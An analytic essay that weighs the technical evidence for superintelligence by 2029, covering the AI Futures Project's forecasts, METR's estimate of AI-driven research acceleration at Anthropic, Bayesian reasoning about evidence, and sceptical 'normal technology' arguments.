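# How much technical evidence there is for near-term superintelligence

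## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea dates back to the 1960s, but the claim that such a system is close is much more recent. Its proponents now include independent forecasters and the heads of several AI companies. Other researchers reply that the evidence does not support the claim, or that current methods cannot produce superintelligence. The near-term claim is that a superintelligence will exist by the end of 2029.

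People use "superintelligence" in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term familiar, defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The MIT researcher Max Tegmark told CBS News that a system smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count, a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual in each field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of "early versions of true superintelligence" and of a later stage when AI would do better research than the best scientists,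 according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026).

The term is sometimes used more loosely. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, called current models "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but warned that they still fall short in common sense, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. A system that surpasses people only in mathematics is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. An executive order of 29 September 2026, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, makes "Super Intelligence" the official name for whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Under that definition superintelligence has existed for decades, so official statements that use the term this way have no bearing on the forecast.

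### Milestones between present systems and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is a system that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary so much that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has largely dropped the term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead.

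| Milestone | Meaning | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replaces the whole coding staff of a leading AI project | Equals the output of the project's human coders working without AI, on 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research and development, making all human researchers obsolete | Qualifies as an automated coder and matches the project's top researcher in research taste |
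| Superintelligent AI researcher | Stands far above the top human researcher | Its lead over the top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Does those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

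"Research taste" is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The first three milestones cover only AI research, while the last two cover all fields. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so the model is weakest where its claim extends beyond AI research.

For AI researchers, the group applies the "twice the lead" rule by measuring ability in standard deviations above the median. If the top researcher at a company is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations up, a superintelligent AI researcher must be another 6.2 higher, at 9.3. A normal distribution would produce that level of ability in about one person in 10²⁰. No such person has ever lived, so the forecasters imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths. Nobody can test a system against a human comparison group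 at that level, so evidence that such a system is coming has to be indirect.

Forecasts can also differ only because they define the milestone differently. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median date of 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and of 2116 for "all human occupations becoming fully automatable". An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. In separate forecasts, the two dates would look like a deep disagreement about technology, even though only the wording of the question differed. A forecast date therefore means little without its milestone. The AI Futures Project's own recent move to 2027, for example, is a date for an "intelligence explosion". That year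 appears in the title of a November 2026 update listed among the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### From Good's argument to a chain of inference

That phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

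The definition implies that the machine could design better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as data, runs short. For example, if a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the percentage gain keeps halving, every generation improves on the last but the total gain levels off at about 21%. Good's argument also applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists, and it gives no date for the first one.

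The present-day claim starts earlier, from systems that are plainly not ultraintelligent, and it needs a longer chain:

1. Scores on tests of AI systems rise.
2. The ability behind the scores carries over to real work.
3. AI systems come to automate AI research.
4. The resulting feedback sustains itself.
5. The system that comes out of it exceeds humans across domains.

Each link needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the ones before it hold.

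Two measures based on test scores dominate the debate. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by running models on tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows roughly how long people take. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI. Cunningham and colleagues describe the time horizon and the ECI as common but flawed measures of capability.

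Whether ability carries over to real work depends on the kind of work. Benchmarks favour verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. But much of research consists of judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction. Experts must assess the quality of this work, and they often can't do so until late and disagree when they do. Evidence that ability carries over has to come from people doing their ordinary jobs. It should measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it.

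High uplift can still fall well short of automation. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. A company's models may also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI labour, such as more chips or staff, so the relevant quantity is the *AI-attributable acceleration*, the part of the speed-up that comes from using AI in the research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process.

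There is no dispute that some feedback exists, but it is an open question whether it is strong enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs do not grow. AI research can in principle do this by making algorithms more efficient. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms on the same chips doubles the *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. An intelligence explosion in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use also requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time.

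People often use "recursive self-improvement" for all of this, meaning that AI systems help make better AI systems, but the term blurs these distinctions. In a note for METR, two of the economists behind that paper found that some people use it for any feedback, others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for a process that runs without humans. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is hard to assess until its author says how strong the feedback is.

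Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the benchmarks of AI research, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires, and they allow that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. There is a small precedent in Go. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played against itself millions of times, with no human games to learn from, and within days defeated earlier versions that had already beaten the world's best players. The improvement was confined to Go, where the rules determine at once who has won.

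The chance that the whole chain holds falls quickly as links are added. If someone gives each of the last four links an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance for the whole chain is about 41%. But superintelligence could also arrive by another route. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the explosion fizzles out and superintelligence arrives later, after further increases in computing power. If the fourth link failed, that would be strong evidence against superintelligence before 2030, but much weaker evidence against it ever arriving.

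Claims about what a superintelligence would want, and what it could do in the world, require a further step. In his best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. The longer extract on Bookmate includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument for the explosion doesn't establish whether that condition would hold, and someone could accept all five links without knowing anything about the system's goals.

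### When an observation is a constraint

Many observations fit the near-term claim, but far fewer help decide whether it is true. The standard way to tell which ones help is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

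Someone who gives superintelligence by 2029 a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. An observation that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2, and it moves those odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Reaching even odds from the same start would take a ratio of 9. An observation that both sides predicted with equal confidence has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. A new record on a coding benchmark usually has a ratio close to 1, because people who think progress is fast but will stop short of superintelligence expected the record too.

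A *constraint* is an observation that makes some claims about future systems markedly less probable than their rivals. It can count for or against a claim, and not always with equal strength. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability, and a certain result has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the result appears, the claim's probability rises to 18%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is one third (20% against 60%), and the probability falls to under 4%. There may also be several ways for a claim to be false, and a result can count against some of them but not others. For example, a striking piece of original mathematics by an AI system may count against the view that current methods cannot produce general intelligence, but not against the view that they will produce it slowly.

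Two people can also agree on the ratio and still change their estimates by different amounts. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled pushed many readers towards earlier dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had expected something similar. He contrasts his expectation with that of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A ratio of 2 raises a probability of 10% to 18%, but one of 90% only to 95%. It cannot change a probability of zero, which is why Good, who was committed to this kind of reasoning, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, according to Gizmodo.

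Nobody knows these ratios exactly, and some evidence that sounds direct has a ratio near 1. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on a survey of how its staff used the company's models. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If staff would give much the same answers whether AI was speeding up their work a little or a lot, their answers can't show which is happening. Some evidence is also secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to weigh the evaluators' judgement in place of the data. Even when the ratios are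 known, they can't simply be multiplied together if the observations share a cause. For example, if one new training method raises scores on ten benchmarks, the results are closer to one observation than to ten.

### Trends, mechanisms and bounds

Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A *trend* is a regularity in past data, such as the growth of time horizons. Trends are attractive as evidence because they require no theory. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. But several curves can fit the same data. When Kokotajlo replaced an accelerating curve with a plain exponential in the group's model and kept his other settings the same, the forecast date for the automated coder moved back five years.

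A *mechanism* is a causal account of why the trend exists, and it can imply that the trend will speed up or slow down. Progress on METR's measure and on other benchmarks quickened after 2024. Kokotajlo considered two explanations in December 2025. The first was that time horizons may be starting to accelerate, as theory predicts they will shortly before AI outperforms humans at tasks of every length. The second was that companies may have rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and will have to slow down once it takes up most of their training compute. He leaned towards the second. Both explanations fit the data he had, but the first implies that progress will keep accelerating and the second that it will slow, so later measurements can distinguish them.

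A *theoretical bound* is a proof or physical law that rules something out however clever the system is. For example, no method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing pairs can guarantee to finish in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* comparisons, and a superintelligence would face the same limit. Bounds are the strongest evidence where they apply, because any claim that violates one is false. Infinite capability in finite time, taken literally, would violate any physical limit on computation, and the AI Futures Project's model levels off at an assumed ceiling on intelligence. Near-term superintelligence would require much less than infinite capability, so a bound counts against it only if someone shows that the bound lies below the required level and that the proof's assumptions describe the systems companies actually build.

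## The case that superintelligence could come by 2028

People who think superintelligence could come by 2028 point out that AI capabilities have grown fast for years and that AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. They think this feedback could compress many years of progress into one or two. Several of them shortened their forecasts sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate.

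Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives one of the shortest forecasts. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "something like maybe" one in three, if developers do not slow down. He means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The one-in-three figure sounds as informal as the estimates of AI takeover risk he discussed in his Hinton Lectures that month. He said any such estimate expresses a subjective opinion because no quantitative model of the risk exists, according to the text in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

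Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". "Naively" is an important qualifier, since she also thinks the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a wider range. In February 2026 he put a 90% chance on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought it could well arrive within a few years, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. By this he means a large population of AI systems at the level of top human experts. The 90% estimate is consistent with thinking 2028 is too early, but Amodei takes the short end of the range seriously enough to have published two essays on pacing development. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that the second essay sets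 out what legislation should include.

Two joint documents are more cautious. In a paper of 28 September 2026, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. According to a separate statement, which Clark reprinted on his website, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

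### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that capabilities are growing exponentially. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in the year to November 2026, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

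Broader measures also show fast growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits several curves to four measures and compares how well each curve predicts data the researchers held back. Three of the measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, show that progress has sped up since 2023. The best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, which means progress changed from one steady pace to a faster one. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the premise, but it isn't evidence of feedback, which would make the line bend upwards continuously.

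The second premise is that AI research is largely the kind of work that models are getting better at. Christiano's main precedent is mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power. But it also attracts far more investment, because automating AI research is a major goal of AI companies.

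How far the precedent applies depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. The same model's horizon is therefore roughly 40 to 60 times longer on easily verified tasks than on a company's ordinary work. Amodei answers that models generalise well from verifiable tasks to others, though Mowshowitz lists verification among Amodei's reservations about his own forecast.

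The third premise is that the speed-up is already visible. Christiano named two developments that had changed his mind within two months: the performance of AI systems on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report on Anthropic. He reads the data as consistent with the pace roughly doubling over 6 to 12 months, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Anthropic has warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*. The warning is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because it appears in the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, and companies have good legal reasons to list every risk there.

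The fourth premise is that nobody has identified a bottleneck that would stop the process in time. Christiano accepts that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but he told his Toronto audience that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years, as BetaKit reported. He also points out that the doubling he describes already includes the effects of diminishing returns and limited computing power, which haven't kept progress from speeding up.

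That reply works for a doubling of the pace, but a bottleneck can go unnoticed until research speeds up further. Suppose researchers spend 20% of their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten. AI could still double the pace by doing the other 80% of the work 2.7 times as fast, but even infinitely fast AI labour could not raise it more than fivefold.

If all four premises hold, AI research will be automated, and superintelligence will follow soon after. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He thinks AI systems' current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a human learner, would then disappear fairly quickly.

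Christiano is also unsure about this last step. According to Infobae, he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months and called the data low-confidence. That change doubles the odds, so he treated two dramatic months as fairly modest evidence. If superintelligence within a year requires sustained acceleration, his figures also imply about an even chance that sustained acceleration would produce it in that time.

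### Six routes to a date

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project used this argument to forecast dates. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled and its guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3x to 3x. The same calculation gives a range of 1.2x to 2.4x for AI's contribution.

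A 1.7x acceleration of progress requires much more than a 1.7x gain in staff productivity, because research also needs computing power, which extra labour doesn't supply. If progress grew with the square root of labour, for instance, staff would have to become almost three times as productive. The size of the estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of that size by November.

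| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but gets no faster |
| Labour uplift, extrapolated exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff report their uplift accurately |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Tasks keep moving to higher levels as they have so far |
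| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The effect of each point keeps growing at a steady rate |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 (median) | The 1.7x estimate is correct |

The *research taste* method assumes that AI systems will keep improving as researchers at the recent rate. That rate is faster than the historical one, so a straight-line projection reaches the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so someone who doubts that speed-up could still accept the date.

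The *labour uplift* method relies on what staff report. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained it in August for an earlier milestone, the automated coder. The method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2x, that the extra output doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20x. The extra output would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

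That date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4x in an April survey. A METR experiment found only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers fixed, starting from 4x moves the date up to September 2027, and starting from 1.2x moves it back to May 2029. The forecasters grant that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the trend is still steep unless the overestimate has been growing. An extrapolation of this kind in the November update puts the superhuman AI researcher in mid-2028, the latest of the six dates.

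Anthropic has also published a graph of the share of its research and development tasks at different levels of automation over time. Extending the graph gives late 2027 for full automation. But the share can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the date depends on how the forecaster draws the end of the curve.

The method based on *uplift per ECI point* uses the factor by which each additional point on the capability index multiplies uplift. The forecasters argue that this factor must recently have been growing. For example, one point might raise uplift by 5%, the next by 6% and the one after by 7%. They extend that growth in a straight line. If the self-reported uplift figures are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful automation a year ago, it gives July 2027. The more sceptical view of the past gives the earlier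 date because the present speed-up must then have built up in less time.

Davidson's *toy model* predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This prediction assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, through many orders of magnitude. The model is useful for judging how fast such a singularity would be, but it can't show that one will occur, which is the main point in dispute. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Patel put Kokotajlo's figure at more than 50%.

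The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures with different parameter values. The forecasters keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In these, the median date is February 2027, three months after the update appeared. The date is this early because AI systems in these simulations usually already have high research taste, about that of a median human researcher, and because the simulations include further automation. If the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates move later, because the remaining simulations have slower growth between May and November.

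Filtering the simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations had shown such a speed-up, so the ones that remain come from the edge of his distribution. If the model missed because its structure is wrong, they match the new figure by accident, and there is little reason to trust their later predictions. Lifland and colleagues consider several explanations for the miss, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reach no strong conclusion. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had pushed its coding forecast back by three to five years, largely because it had become less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation. METR has now estimated those speed-ups to be high.

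After weighing everything, all the forecasters expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Lifland, quoted by Mowshowitz, had previously put his median at about 2030. The forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees with the shift toward earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

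The forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The assumption is reasonable, since forecasting what technology allows is different from forecasting what governments and companies will permit, but it makes the forecasts harder to grade. If companies slow down for several months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, people could dispute whether the forecasts were wrong or the slowdown was substantial enough that they no longer applied.

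### How much the agreement between methods proves

Each of these methods is crude, and the best argument for them is that their results agree. Five of the six give 2027 as the date for a superhuman AI researcher, and the sixth gives a date only months later. Their weaknesses also differ. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour method's estimate too early, but several of the simple methods ignore the feedback from automation, which would make their estimates too late. For the conclusion to be badly wrong, most of the methods would have to err in the same direction.

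The methods' errors could well be correlated, because the methods share evidence. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on the forecast. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly and also helps set the parameters of the research taste method. The automation levels come from Anthropic, and in August the uplift method drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Suppose that each of five methods has a typical error of 12 months. If their errors were independent, the average of the five would have a typical error of about 5 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would only reduce the typical error to 11 months.

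If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecast dates would move later. At the bottom of METR's range, the AI-attributable acceleration would be about 1.2x, the same figure the forecasters use for May, so the speed-up would not have grown in six months. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is, because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Ramez Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's report used a metric similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the pace of progress. Anthropic may be ahead, or the large effect there may be partly an artefact of measurement.

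Agreement between methods has also misled the group before. In August, three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar answers, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Within three months they had changed their forecasts by years. The August dates were too late, so the mistake doesn't support people who expect slow progress. But it does show that agreement between the methods is weak evidence that their answers are accurate.

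The authors say they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. That confidence is justified for calculation errors, since a mistake in one method would not affect the other five. It is less convincing for the shared estimate of 1.7x, which is an input to the modelling.

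### From automated researcher to superintelligence

Most of these methods extend only to the superhuman AI researcher. Surveys, benchmark scores and METR's estimate of the pace of progress provide at least some data on development up to that point. There are no data on the step from there to superintelligence, because no AI system has yet replaced a research staff.

Even so, the forecast depends on that step being quick. A forecaster might give a 70% chance to the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If the second requires the first, they are implying a 71% chance that, once AI can automate AI research in 2027, it will match top experts in virtually every field by the end of that year.

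Such a step is hard to forecast, partly because the model has to extend human measurements far beyond any human. The model treats the value of research taste as exponential in standard deviations above the median researcher. If three standard deviations make a researcher's choices 3.7 times as valuable, nine would make them about 50 times as valuable (3.7³ ≈ 51). Comparing excellent researchers with ordinary ones gives people some basis for judging the first number, but they have no such basis for the second. Better judgement might stop adding value long before nine standard deviations, for example if the best available experiments are only ten times better than the usual ones.

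*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, models what happens once AI can replace every human researcher. The result is a significant additional acceleration at about the time AI overtakes top humans in broad areas of science and engineering, which falls between the sceptical view and the most extreme one. Forethought warns that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results.

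Small changes in modelling can greatly affect these forecasts. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a company must train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, and that change alone made very fast takeoffs less likely. A training run takes time even when superhuman researchers plan it, and the same may be true of other steps that the models don't yet include.

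## The case that progress is fast but the evidence stops short of superintelligence

Many researchers accept that AI is improving quickly but think forecasts of superintelligence by 2028 go well beyond the evidence. Some expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because every step between a better model and its effects on the economy takes time. Others think nobody can yet tell whether progress will level off, continue or accelerate.

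### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will take decades, like those of earlier general-purpose technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. A language model is a method, a coding tool built on it is an application, and adoption begins when people and firms decide to use the tool.

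Electricity is their main precedent. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote by Narayanan, recounts how factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. The gains came only after they reorganised factories around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring. Narayanan thinks the equivalent stage for AI has not really started, even in software.

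Critics reply that the precedent may not fit. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that effects that arrive gradually at first can still break with the past. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and raises the question of what will be left for them once machines do mental work too. Narayanan answers that people will direct and control the machines, much as an operator controls a crane.

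The evidence on use is mixed. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, but that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Part of the delay was therefore due to a product flaw that one release could fix.

Most of this argument is about AI's effects on the world, whereas the near-term claim is that a superintelligence will exist soon. Narayanan uses the example of expecting a superintelligence to cure cancer. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, so a system could be far better than the best scientists at designing drugs and still have cured nobody by 2035. If it were equally good in other fields, it would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

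Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that fears of catastrophe often confuse capability with power. A system's power depends greatly on the environment in which people let it operate. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he can out-think them. This distinction matters for what a superintelligence could do, but it doesn't settle whether one is coming.

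Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments bears on whether superintelligence can exist. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as wide a margin as it does in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology.

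With that answer, whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on what the human team it is compared with may use. If the team may use the same AI system, it can always adopt the system's answers, so the system can hardly beat the team by much. Superintelligence then becomes almost impossible by definition, even if the system could do all the work without the team.

### Adoption inside AI companies

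The feedback loop behind the short forecasts needs adoption at only a few companies, so it wouldn't slow down if hospitals and courts didn't use AI at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to taking short snippets from chatbots, and then to letting agents write entire files. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. Narayanan agrees that this adoption was quick, writing that within about a year many software companies and teams basically reached the point where AI writes all their code.

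Narayanan draws a different lesson from it, because these companies still need engineers, they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. His keynote estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of an engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would do only 1.5 times as much work. He expects a similar limit in research, where people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task, but the hard-to-formalise work between tasks will remain a human bottleneck.

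This is a better argument than slow adoption because it also covers companies that adopt AI at once and still gain little. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, counts against the argument, while OpenAI's finding of only a small increase fits it well. Narayanan adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone gets ideas from similar models, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

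### Well-specified tasks and all the others

In a report quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but limits this finding to "well-specified tasks." The finding does not establish the same trend on all tasks.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the forecasts fail because benchmarks favour verifiable tasks and so hide the messiness of real work. He calculates that benchmark-based projections of the time horizon are more than 30 times too long for the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion, had said that there could be a significant gap between benchmarks and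 real work.

If time horizons on real work stayed thirty times shorter than on the benchmark, the forecasts would only be delayed. Thirtyfold is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's case therefore depends on his further claim that the gap is widening because the horizon on real work is growing more slowly.

The way companies train models is one reason to expect such a gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics and coding it is easier to check an answer than to find one. Developers can have a model produce huge numbers of problems and solutions and train the next model on the ones that pass the check, but they have no comparable filter for research proposals.

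Benchmark scores can also rise without showing whether agents have become more reliable. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. The first agent can work alone on the tasks it has mastered, but someone has to check everything the second one does. None of the benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two. When the team tested about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

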